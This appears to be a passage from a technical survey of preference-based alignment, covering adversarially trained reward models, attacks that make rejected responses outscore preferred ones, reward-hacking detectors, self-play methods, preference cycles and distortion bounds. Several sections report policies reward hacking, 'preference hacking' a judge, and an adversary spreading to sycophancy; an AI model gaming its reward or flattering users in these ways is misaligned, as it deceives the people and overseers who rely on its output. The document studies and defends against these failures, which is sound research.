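The whole procedure takes 672 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s, compared with 224 for standard RLHF. Of the extra 448 hours, 384 go to training the adversary twice and 64 to retraining the reward model twice. Bukharin and colleagues consider the extra time worthwhile, but they acknowledge that the search can't find a mistake that both reward models make, since R₂ would also give the bad response a high score.

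### Attacks that adversarial training misses

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that Bukharin and colleagues never tested their strengthened reward models against standard attacks. A model that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. Tamber and colleagues therefore trained reward models on several kinds of attack at once, then tested whether editing rejected responses step by step could make them outscore the preferred ones.

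| Attack | Success against an ordinary reward model | After combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word changes guided by the model's own gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Natural-looking word changes | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Adding an unrelated sentence to a good response | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The added-sentence attack counts as successful if it raises the score at all. The other attacks could take up to 512 steps, with 256 candidate edits at each, so high success rates are unsurprising, and the number of steps needed is more informative. After combined training, simple edits needed 276 steps on average, up from 98, while natural-looking changes needed only 83, up from 49. No training method completely stopped any of the attacks.

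The combined training also improved RLHF slightly. Gemini 3 Flash compared policies trained with the two kinds of reward model. At a moderate strength of adversarial training, the policy trained with the strengthened reward model won about 46% of comparisons and lost 40% to 43%, depending on the KL penalty. It also stayed closer to the reference policy. These differences were statistically significant. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

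Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a detector alongside the adversary. The detector learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity, and during RLHF it reduces the reward for any response that looks like one. The team found that exploits can spread between tasks. An adversary trained to game coding problems also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. The detector also helped suppress exploits in areas where it had not been trained.

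Reward models were still easy to fool in 2026. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on 1,203 pairs of a good response and one that exploits a weakness, and found severe failures on particular kinds of exploit. Its remedy, which needs no adversary and no further training, finds directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to known exploits and removes them from the final layer that produces the score. This worked better than fine-tuning the reward model, so retraining may not be the best use of the bad examples developers find.

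Another approach is to write the corrections as rules. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps an ordinary reward model but has a language model check the policy's responses for new forms of reward hacking during training. When the language model finds one, it writes a rule against it, and a judge model penalizes responses that break the rule.

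Other researchers replace the single score with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge model checks. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the policy writes several answers to a prompt, a second model writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. The rubric writer gets a higher reward when its criteria separate the answers, so the criteria become finer as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the rubric writer only when the scores no longer distinguish between answers.

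*RubricArmor* (2026) also develops its rubrics through adversarial revision. It tested three policies on five aspects of quality outside their training domain, using physician-written criteria that were not used in training. All 15 scores improved, while every competing method lowered at least one score.

### When reward models disagree and when people do

APO and Adv-RM both produce a Bradley-Terry reward model with one score per response, so neither can represent people who want different things. Both also add comparisons with a predetermined winner, which can make people appear to agree more than they do.

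Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the golden answer is A. A reward model fitted only to the human comparisons would learn a score gap of log 1.5, or 0.41. In the golden pairs, A beats B every time. If both parts of APO's loss count equally, the reward model learns that A wins 80% of the time, a gap of 1.39. This may partly explain why APO's calibration got worse. Its golden answers also included thousands of stock refusals, which always counted as better than the policy's answer, although people often disagree about when a model should refuse.

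A reward model that keeps adapting could, in principle, preserve variety in the policy's answers. In Ma and colleagues' example, the golden source gives answer A 80% of the time. If the policy gives A 90% of the time, the ideal reward for B becomes 0.81 higher than for A, whereas a fixed reward model would still score A higher. This preserves a range of views only to the extent that the golden answers reflect one, and in these experiments they came from GPT-4 or GPT-5-Chat. The policy may also lose some of the variety in the golden answers. In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, a simple student imitated a teacher whose answers formed several clusters. Ordinary fine-tuning spread the student's answers across all the clusters, while adversarial training concentrated them on those the student could reach.

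Adv-RM raises a different issue because it uses the word "disagreement" for a gap between two reward models. That is a sign of error, and it can occur whether or not people disagree:

| | Reward models agree | Reward models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | A clear, correct answer to a factual question | A long answer with gibberish in the middle, which one model scores highly |
| **People disagree** | A short answer and a long one, each with half of the users behind it | A divisive type of answer that was rare in the training data |

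The case of the short and long answers shows why disagreement between reward models can't substitute for disagreement between users. Two reward models trained on the same large set of comparisons will both learn that the answers are tied, so they will agree even though the users are split in half. More data makes reward models agree, but it doesn't change what people want. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses the standard statistical terms, calling uncertainty from a model's limited knowledge epistemic and variation in the preferences themselves aleatoric.

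Confusing the two could do harm if the reward models had learned from different groups of people. An answer that one group likes and the other dislikes would then score high on R₁ and low on R₂, just like an adversarial example, and Adv-RM would add it to the training data as a losing answer. With λ around 10, the preferences of R₂'s group would dominate. The examples Bukharin and colleagues show are mostly gibberish or have other obvious faults, so there is no sign that this happened in their experiments, but they did not test for it.

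People often disagree in the data that reward models learn from. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Annotators differed on which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases with only slight preferences. The researchers examined samples of these disagreements by hand and traced most of them to ambiguous prompts or to differences in taste, such as how long or technical an answer should be. Errors played a part in 14% of the sample from one dataset and 24% from the other.

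They then checked whether reward models could tell these contested pairs from pairs on which annotators agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing scores 0.5, a version of the Skywork model that Adv-RM attacked scored 0.49, and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 0.40. Both tend to favor one response about as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree. Training a smaller Bradley-Terry model on every annotator's choice, instead of the majority's, didn't help.

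Removing the contested pairs doesn't solve the problem either. The original public release of HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets, left out examples with high disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues trained their reward models on a companion set of preference labels for HelpSteer2.

A reward model can learn to recognize contested responses if it predicts a spread of scores as well as an average. Zhang and colleagues trained one to do this using all the annotators' labels, including how strongly each person felt. It scored 0.62 at spotting contested pairs in the first dataset and predicted people's choices about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model (66.4% versus 66.3%). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the same idea with four datasets that record annotators' disagreements.

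How developers use the spread matters as much as measuring it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement between models separately from disagreement between annotators, but treats both as reasons to trust a reward less. Under such a rule, an answer that half the users love and half dislike would rank below a bland one with the same average score.

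## Whether these methods do without a reward model

APO and Adv-RM are designed to improve a reward model, so they still need one. SPPO and SPIN are harder to classify. Wu and colleagues describe their aim as RLHF "without a reward model", but SPPO's responses are judged by PairRM (short for "pairwise reward model"), which they call "a small-sized reward model".

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses the term "reward model" in a narrow sense, for a model that gives each response a Bradley-Terry score. In a broader sense, the term covers any trained model that judges responses while the policy learns. PairRM is a reward model only in the broader sense.

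### What judges the responses

| Method | What decides which response is better | Separate trained judge? | One score per response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | People's comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | People's comparisons | No | Yes, an implicit reward |
| SPPO | PairRM's predictions of people's choices | Yes | No, a probability for each pair |
| SPIN | A rule that the example answer always wins | No | Yes, an implicit reward |
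| APO | People's comparisons, plus a rule that the golden answer wins | Yes | Yes |
| Adv-RM | People's comparisons, plus bad responses that a second reward model exposes | Yes | Yes |

SPPO avoids only the single score, and SPIN avoids only the separate judge. Swamy and colleagues' SPO avoided both, but only in simulated tasks where a programmed rule supplied the comparisons. Training a language model this way would require people to keep comparing new responses throughout training, an expense that a trained judge is meant to avoid.

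You can't always tell from a method's name what kind of judge it uses. Direct Nash Optimization, proposed by another team in 2024, starts from the same game as SPPO. But Wu and colleagues point out that in its experiments, the researchers built preference pairs from numerical scores that GPT-4 gave each response. Pairs ranked by score can't form a cycle, so the theory's ability to handle cycles couldn't help in these experiments.

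None of the methods in the table uses annotators' identities. PairRM predicts the same probability for every user, SPIN ignores who wrote each example, and the others pool everyone's comparisons.

### One equation for SPIN and SPPO

Shangzhe Li and colleagues argue in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that SPIN, SPPO and several related methods all involve a reward after all. They describe each one as a game between a policy π and a reward function r:

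max over r, min over π: E[ g( E[r(x, y\*)] − E[r(x, y)] ) − ψ(r) ]

Here y\* comes from the source that the policy should imitate, y comes from the policy, and the outer average is over prompts. Training pushes the reward function to score the source's answers above the policy's, and pushes the policy to close the gap. The function g returns either the gap itself or log σ of the gap. The term ψ(r) limits how large the rewards can get. Without g and ψ, this is the APO objective with its sign reversed.

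In practice the two players take turns, and β · log(π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)) replaces r, where πₜ is the current policy. One network can then play both roles, as in SPIN.

Different choices of g and ψ produce different methods:

| Method | Source of the target | g(t) | Limit on the reward | Distance that training reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Example answers | log σ(t) | A cap of any height | KL divergence |
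| Linear SPIN | Example answers | t | A cap of any height | Total variation |
| SPIF | Example answers | t | Penalty on r² | Chi-squared |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | log σ(t) | A cap of any height | KL divergence |
| SPPO | Preference model | t | Penalty on r² | Chi-squared |
| INPO | Preference model | t | Penalty on r² | Chi-squared |

Total variation and chi-squared also measure how far apart two distributions are. INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization) is another way to approach the equilibrium policy, with an added penalty for moving away from the initial model. The same paper introduces the algorithm SPIF.

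SPPO is the least obvious fit, since it has no example answers to imitate. Li and colleagues treat each response as partly a winner and partly a loser. If w is its win rate against the current policy, it counts as a winner with weight w and as a loser with weight 1 − w. The reward function then maximizes the average of

(2w − 1) · r − c · r²

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The best reward for each response is (w − ½)/c, or its win rate minus one half, rescaled. Replacing r with the log ratio gives SPPO's squared loss.

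### What the new algorithm gained

SPIF, short for self-play imitation finetuning, applies the squared loss to SPIN's data. The target for β times the log ratio is 0.5 for the example answer and −0.5 for the model's own answer. SPPO would set the same targets if its preference model gave the example answer a 100% chance of winning. The scale also matches, because SPIF's β of 0.001 equals 1/η for the η of 1,000 that Wu and colleagues published for SPPO. SPIF also has a term that keeps each round's model close to the previous one, but the main difference is that SPIF always treats the example answer as the winner, while SPPO uses a preference model to compare answers.

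The point of the squared penalty is to keep rewards within bounds. Suppose people give an answer 80% of the time and the model gives it 20% of the time. SPIN's ideal reward for that answer is log 4, or 1.39, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If the model gives the answer only 0.01% of the time, the reward rises to 9.0, and it has no upper limit. SPIF's ideal reward is

(1/c) · (people's probability − model's probability) / (people's probability + model's probability)

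When c is 2, as in the experiments, this is 0.3 in the first case and just under 0.5 in the second, and it cannot exceed 0.5.

Li and colleagues tested SPIF on the same 50,000 UltraChat examples they used to compare SPIN with SFT. SPACE, the other method in the table, is the successor to SPIN that classifies each answer separately. Each self-play method ran for three rounds, and the scores are averages over five runs.

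| | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, four benchmarks | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, four benchmarks | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, four benchmarks | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 36.9 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 88.6 |

SPIF has the highest average in every row, but its lead over SFT on the four benchmarks is only 0.7 to 1.8 points. SPIF also trained more steadily than SPIN. The size of SPIN's updates, measured by the gradient, started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100. In a longer run on Qwen3-4B, scores leveled off after the third round. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that self-play can't take a model beyond the target it imitates.

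### How far the word "reward" stretches

The equation shows that SPIN and SPPO are more similar than their stated aims suggest, but it doesn't show that SPPO implicitly relies on a fixed score for each response. Any trained policy has a log ratio relative to the policy it started from, even after ordinary SFT, so counting a log ratio as a reward would mean that every training method has a reward.

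It is more useful to ask whether the ranking of responses stays the same when the opponent changes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a higher score has a higher win rate against every possible opponent. SPPO's rewards don't work this way. In the three-person cycle, where each response beats the next two times in three, the win rates depend on how often the current policy gives each response:

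| Current policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Win rate of y₁ | Win rate of y₂ | Win rate of y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 51.7% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |

y₃ goes from first place to last, although nobody's preferences have changed. Wu and colleagues call the win rate "exactly the reward SPPO aims to maximize", which is accurate as long as it is clear that the reward changes every round.

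SPIN's reward also changes, but for a different reason. It measures how much more typical an answer is of the examples than of the current model's output, which changes during training. The reward is a single number, as in standard RLHF, but it doesn't estimate what people prefer. Of the methods Li and colleagues analyze, iterative DPO comes closest to using a reward in the ordinary sense, because their proof for it assumes that Bradley-Terry scores generate the preferences.

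### The case that a pairwise judge is a real change

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, provide a way to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the game. They replace the win rate P in Nash learning with other payoffs, including the log odds, log(P/(1 − P)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log odds are the difference between two scores, and the game reduces to standard RLHF without its KL penalty. Shi and colleagues prove that even if the model doesn't hold, the equilibrium policy under this payoff uses only responses from the Smith set, as in Nash learning, provided there are no ties. Standard RLHF's objective can therefore handle cyclic preferences if its judge can represent them.

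Munos and colleagues also found that a pairwise preference model was slightly more accurate than a reward model. They trained both, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On comparisons that people had made with high confidence, the preference model's accuracy peaked at about 78% and the reward model's at about 76%. Wu and colleagues cite this result as part of their motivation for SPPO.

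The two-point gain is small and comes from one dataset, and it may have nothing to do with preference cycles. A preference model takes both summaries as input, so it can detect a detail that one includes and the other omits, while a reward model scores each summary separately. This advantage would exist even if everyone agreed on a single ranking.

If the majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, any set of scores gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, and the best set gets only one wrong. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, about 6% of random populations had a cycle. At that rate, the best possible reward model would misjudge the majority on 2% of pairs. Munos and colleagues measured a gap of the same size, but their test scored individual choices. A reward model that misjudges the majority on a pair still agrees with the minority, so it would lose less than two points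 on such a test.

### What a pairwise judge leaves unsolved

A preference model still learns from pooled comparisons, so it is no better than a reward model at distinguishing disagreement from indifference.

A policy can also exploit a preference model. Munos and colleagues suggest that optimizing preferences directly could avoid reward hacking, but they report a possible case of "preference hacking" in their own experiments. They trained one policy only to beat the fixed initial model. With PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model, as the judge, this policy beat the initial model 94% of the time but beat a policy from standard RLHF only 15% of the time. This is weak evidence of hacking, because the policy had the lowest score of all the trained policies against the initial model when the judge was the preference model used in training. A policy that had learned to exploit that model should have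 scored well, although the scores include a KL penalty that may have lowered its result. The growth in IPO's answers under PairRM is a clearer example.

The third problem is specific to pairwise judges. If 70% of people prefer A to B, then 30% prefer B to A, so the two probabilities must add up to one. A reward model guarantees this because it subtracts one score from the other. A preference model that reads two responses in order may not. Munos and colleagues' model, for example, starts as a language model with a prompt that labels the responses "Summary 1" and "Summary 2", and the probabilities it gives before and after swapping them may not add up to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use, including those of Munos and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, don't guarantee that the probabilities add up.

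They prove that this can make the equilibrium policy choose a response that loses to all the others. Suppose three responses form a cycle with majorities of two thirds, and a fourth loses to each of them by 52% to 48%. The preference model underrates whichever response comes first, especially in lopsided contests:

| True share who prefer the first response | Preference model's estimate |
|---|---|
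| 67% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 48% | 47% |
| 33% | 25% |

An even mix of the three cyclic responses now has an estimated win rate of (60 + 50 + 25)/3 = 45% against any one of them. The fourth response has an estimated win rate of 47% against each, so always giving it looks safer, even though a majority prefers each of the other three.

The equilibrium is much more robust when there is a Condorcet winner. Shi and colleagues prove that the policy still chooses that response as long as the preference model puts each pair on the correct side of 50% in both orders. Developers can also make the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1 by running the pair in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judgments.

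### How often preferences form cycles

Recent measurements of cycles mostly concern AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) introduces a large dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, and also tests how consistently language models judge such answers. When a judge prefers A to B and B to C, the test checks whether it also prefers A to C.

| Judge | Rate of cycles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
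| Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

A judge that chose at random would complete a cycle in half of these cases, so some of the measured cycles may be noise. Others may come from the order of the answers. If a judge sees the pairs as A and B, B and C, and C and A, and always picks the first answer, it produces a cycle even if it has no preference among them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which tests Llama 3 models for cycles on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, varies the order to reduce this bias.

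Preference cycles weaken the case for a pairwise model when they come from a judge's mistakes. A reward model would remove these cycles, while an equilibrium policy would reflect them as if they were real preferences and might spread its probability over responses that people consider worse.

There is less evidence about people. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found a cycle in the preferences of Danish voters. This shows that real majorities can form cycles, but one example doesn't show how often they do, and voters choosing between politicians may not resemble annotators comparing chatbot answers.

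Even if circular preferences were common among people, that wouldn't prove that developers need a pairwise model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fits several orderings at once to a language model's choices and recovers coherent orderings from data that look circular when pooled. The three-person cycle has the same structure, since each person's choices follow from their own scores. Three reward models, one per person, would reproduce the cycle exactly and also show what each person wants, which a single preference model can't show.

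One test that needs no new annotation is to take a trained preference model, find the scores for each prompt's responses that best reproduce its predictions, and check how accurately those scores predict people's choices. If the scores are as accurate as the preference model, the model's advantage comes from processing two responses together, and a reward model trained on its predictions could keep most of the benefit. If the scores are less accurate, the preference model has learned something that scores can't express.

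Testing whether the preferences contain real cycles would take new data. The same people would need to compare every pair among at least three responses to each prompt, in both orders and more than once, and researchers would need to record who made each choice. They could use the repeated choices to estimate how many cycles come from noise, and the identities to tell whether the rest arise within individuals or only between them. They could then train a single reward model, a set of reward models, and a preference model that judges responses in pairs on the same comparisons, and test them on new ones. The case for the preference model would be strong if it did best on the responses that form stable cycles. If the set of reward models did as well, it would be better to stop pooling the annotators' choices.

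## Whether the equilibrium policy satisfies people on average

An equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against any rival, but each comparison counts the same whether the person's preference is slight or strong. A policy could therefore win most comparisons by a slight preference and badly disappoint the people who preferred the rival's response. Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this can reduce average satisfaction under both Nash learning and standard RLHF. In the worst case, Nash learning loses less, even when majority preferences form no cycle.

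### Private utilities and noisy choices

In their model, each person has a private utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response y, which measures how much that person would value getting it. The chance that the person chooses y₁ over y₂ is

σ(β · (u(y₁) − u(y₂)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to each person separately rather than to the whole population. β measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities and is unrelated to the KL weight of the same name. Gölz and colleagues call it a temperature, though a higher β means less noise. With β at 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If the utilities are 1 and 0.8, the rate drops to 73%.

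The aim is a policy with a high average utility across people, but a training method sees only their comparisons. Distortion measures the resulting loss:

distortion = worst case over populations of [ best achievable average utility / average utility of the method's policy ]

A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that for some population, the method achieves half of the best achievable average. If a KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference policy, the best achievable average is the highest among policies within that limit.

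| | No KL limit | No KL limit, β = 5 | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | (½ + o(1))β | 2.5 | (½ + o(1))β |
| Nash learning | (½ + o(1))β | 2.5 | (½ + o(1))β |
| RLHF and DPO | At least (1 − o(1))β, at most on the order of β² | Between 3.5 and 6.4 | Can be exponential in β, or unbounded |

Here o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero as β grows. The exact figure for Nash learning is

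(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.00 when β is 10. So at β = 5, even the best method may deliver only 40% of the achievable average. To get a sense of realistic values, Gölz and colleagues suppose that people pick their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time. That gives a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34, which they consider reasonable for a worst case.

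### Why some loss is unavoidable

The loss comes from the shape of the logistic function, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. With β at 5, a utility gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 62%. A gap of 1 raises it from 50% to 99%, so a gap ten times as large produces only about four times the increase. Strong preferences therefore have too little influence on win rates compared with weak ones.

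Suppose a fifth of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Against any other response, a wins

0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8% ≈ 50%

of the time. (The exact tie comes with a minority of 19.9%.) The other responses also tie with each other, so every comparison is a coin toss and no amount of data can reveal which response is a. Yet a has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08. If there are many responses, a method has almost no chance of finding a, so it delivers about 40% of the achievable average. Gölz and colleagues' proof uses this kind of population, with the majority's utility of 0.1 and the size of the minority both shrinking toward zero.

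When people each make several comparisons, a method that tracks who made which choice might be able to find option *a*. RLHF and Nash learning don't track this, so the same lower bound applies to them however many comparisons each person makes.

The proof that Nash learning does no worse than this limit is short. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · u − (σ(β) − ½) · v

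The factor β/4 is the slope of the curve at its steepest point, where the two utilities are equal. The factor σ(β) − ½ is how far the probability rises above one half when the utility gap is largest. Averaging over people and responses turns the left side into one policy's win rate against another, minus one half, and puts the two policies' average utilities on the right side.

Now let the first policy be the equilibrium policy and the second be the one with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero. Rearranging gives

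best average utility / equilibrium policy's average utility ≤ (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½)

At β = 5, this bound is 1.25/0.493, or 2.53. The argument also works with a KL limit, because the best policy within the limit is one of the opponents that the equilibrium policy must at least tie. The proof for standard RLHF uses the Borda count and applies the inequality twice, so its upper bound is the square of this one.

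A ratio can make a small loss look large. In the example with response a, the loss is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as the ratio approaches 2.53, both averages approach zero. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) proved in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the guarantee is much better when a single policy can come close to giving everyone their favorite response. Suppose everyone values their favorite at 1 and the best single policy averages 0.88. With β at 5, the equilibrium policy averages at least 0.70, while the general bound guarantees only 0.35. If everyone has the same favorite, the equilibrium policy does as well as the best single policy.

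### How a KL limit can mislead RLHF

Gölz and colleagues' example of exponential distortion has two groups of people and three responses. With β at 5, the numbers are:

| | Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 6.3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for group 2 | 93.7% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Win rate against c | | 4.8% | 6.9% | – |

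Suppose annotators compare a and b with c a hundred times as often as they compare a with b. Response b does slightly better than a against c, because group 1 almost always picks b over c. Annotators prefer a to b 69% of the time, but those comparisons are too rare to affect the fit much, so the reward model scores b above a.

Without a KL limit this does no harm, because c has the highest score and the policy moves to c. But if the reference policy gives a and b almost half the time each and hardly ever gives c, the limit can allow the policy to move freely between a and b while keeping c rare. RLHF then selects b, which has a third of a's average utility. At β = 10, the same construction makes a's average utility about 220 times b's. Nash learning selects a in both cases, because a beats b.

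Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of β, if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. They point out that this could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes between language models, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

The example depends on annotators mostly judging a response that the reference policy almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer much of this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author with the original paper. They study a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to β times B, where B limits how far the log probabilities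 under the reference policy can differ from those under the source of the compared responses. When the two match, the distortion is proportional to β, as it is for Nash learning, though possibly with a larger constant. A plain-language summary of the later paper describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

For developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses, this removes most of the large difference between the two methods. Developers who train on a public dataset of other models' responses have more reason to worry. Nash learning avoids the problem only if its preference model is accurate on rarely compared pairs such as a and b.

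### The five-person population with utilities

The five people who chose between colors earlier had rankings but no utilities. Suppose these utilities lie behind the rankings:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three people | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Three of the five people like blue best, but red is better on average because those three would be nearly as happy with red, while the other two get nothing from blue.

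Whether the equilibrium policy answers "red" depends on the noise. With β at 5, the three pick blue over red 73% of the time, while the other two pick red 99% of the time, so blue wins 44% of its comparisons with red. Red also beats green, so the equilibrium policy always answers "red". With less noise, at a β of 20, the three pick blue 98% of the time, and blue beats red 59% to 41%. The equilibrium policy then always answers "blue" and achieves 68% of the achievable average satisfaction. The policy switches from red to blue at a β of about 8.

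More reliable choices thus lead to a worse result. When people choose inconsistently between two responses, the inconsistency shows that they value them almost equally. As β grows, this information disappears and weak preferences count as much as strong ones, which is why the distortion bounds grow with β.

However, Gölz and colleagues' guarantee relies on people making more mistakes when less is at stake, and on the Bradley-Terry formula describing how many more. Suppose instead that people always know which color they prefer but click at random in a fifth of their comparisons out of inattention. Blue then beats red 58% of the time, whether the three people care about the difference a little or a lot.

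A second set of utilities, with the same rankings, makes blue the better answer:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Three people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.84 |

If annotators compare every pair equally often, the equilibrium policy and the reward model's favorite are:

| | Better on average | Both methods, β = 5 | Equilibrium policy, β = 20 | Reward model, β = 20 |
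|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of utilities | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| Second set of utilities | Blue | Blue | Blue | Red |

At β = 5, both methods are right for both populations. At β = 20, the two populations produce almost the same comparisons, with win rates differing by at most two percentage points. Each method gives the same answer for both populations, so it is right for only one. The distortion bounds compare the methods on their own worst-case populations, so RLHF can do better on others, as it does with the first set of utilities.

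### When the majority is right

With only two responses and no KL limit, the equilibrium policy and standard RLHF both follow the majority, so neither has an advantage. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example where 70% of people mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly oppose it. However strongly the 30% object, the option still wins 51% of comparisons. Because its model doesn't cap utilities, the average loss can be arbitrarily large. Gölz and colleagues rule this out by capping everyone's utility at 1, which also limits how much any one person's objection can count.

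Aouad and colleagues prove that if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, a majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. An unconstrained equilibrium policy would then choose the response with the highest average utility. Standard RLHF could still choose a worse one, because its fit can give the least weight to the people with the strongest preferences. The first set of color utilities isn't symmetric, since three people gain a little from blue and two lose a lot.

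Economists' models of choice often assume this symmetry, but it may not hold for chatbot responses. In the earlier Pell Grant example, most users gain a little when the chatbot leaves out the grant and a few may lose a lot, so an equilibrium policy could also leave it out.

Aouad and colleagues also ran a simulation that didn't assume symmetry, using digital twins, which are simulated people calibrated to real ones. They trained a reward model with a different loss so that its scores followed the majority on each pair as closely as possible. This model disagreed with the population's average utilities on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% under the standard loss. The result supports paying more attention to majorities, but the improved method was still a reward model with one score per response and didn't involve a game between policies.

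### From one prompt to a language model

Gölz and colleagues' bounds apply to one prompt with a fixed list of responses. They assume that the method has unlimited comparisons and finds its best policy exactly. The paper also has a version for limited data, but its error term grows quickly as the rarest response on the list becomes rarer. A language model can produce a practically endless number of responses, most of which no annotator will see. The method has to estimate how people would judge them from comparisons of other responses, and the bounds don't cover errors in those estimates.

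Average utility is also only one possible goal. Halpern and colleagues compare two responses. The first gives everyone a utility of 2, while the second gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many people would consider the first response fairer.

Brodkey and colleagues tested Nash learning on real ratings, though not on a language model. In a public tasting, 3,369 people rated four coffees. The researchers treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison for each person in the training data, and evaluated the resulting policy on held-out people's ratings. They reported the distortion for whichever of six groups the policy served worst, with the whole population counted as one of the six. At β = 4, the worst-group distortion averaged 1.27, so the whole population's average was at most 1.27, compared with a theoretical worst case of 2.07.

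When the simulated choices had no noise, the theory guaranteed nothing, but the figure was still only 1.28. But the test was easy, since serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12 on the same measure. Brodkey and colleagues didn't include standard RLHF, so their results don't show which method satisfies people better.

A direct comparison would need people to both rate and compare a language model's responses to many prompts. Researchers would use only the comparisons to train one policy with RLHF and another with Nash learning, keeping both equally close to the reference policy. New people from the same population would then rate the two policies' responses. Researchers could test Oko and colleagues' explanation by running the experiment twice, once with comparisons of the reference policy's responses and once with comparisons of other models' responses. If they are right, RLHF should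 do about as well as Nash learning in the first run and could fall behind in the second.

The ratings would also show whether people choose less consistently when they value two responses almost equally. Extra comparisons can't fully replace ratings. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that, for any fixed number of repeated comparisons per person, two populations can answer in the same way but have opposite rankings by average utility. However, one person's 9 out of 10 may mean the same as another's 7, so researchers could check ratings against other signs of how much people care, such as how long they take to choose. Halpern and colleagues note that this time can carry information that the choice leaves out.

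## Whether minority preferences are represented

A policy can satisfy people on average while always giving the same minority the answer they prefer less. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer answer A to a question and 40% prefer answer B. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives A, because a policy that sometimes gives B loses to one that always gives A.

### What a KL penalty does to a 60–40 split

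Now add a KL penalty with weight τ, and suppose the reference policy gives each answer half the time. The equilibrium policy then gives A with probability

σ(0.1/τ)

The 0.1 comes from A's win rate being 10 percentage points higher than B's, whichever answer the opponent gives. The formula equals 60% only if τ is about 0.247. At τ = 0.1 the policy gives A 73% of the time, and at τ = 0.01 it gives A more than 99.99% of the time.

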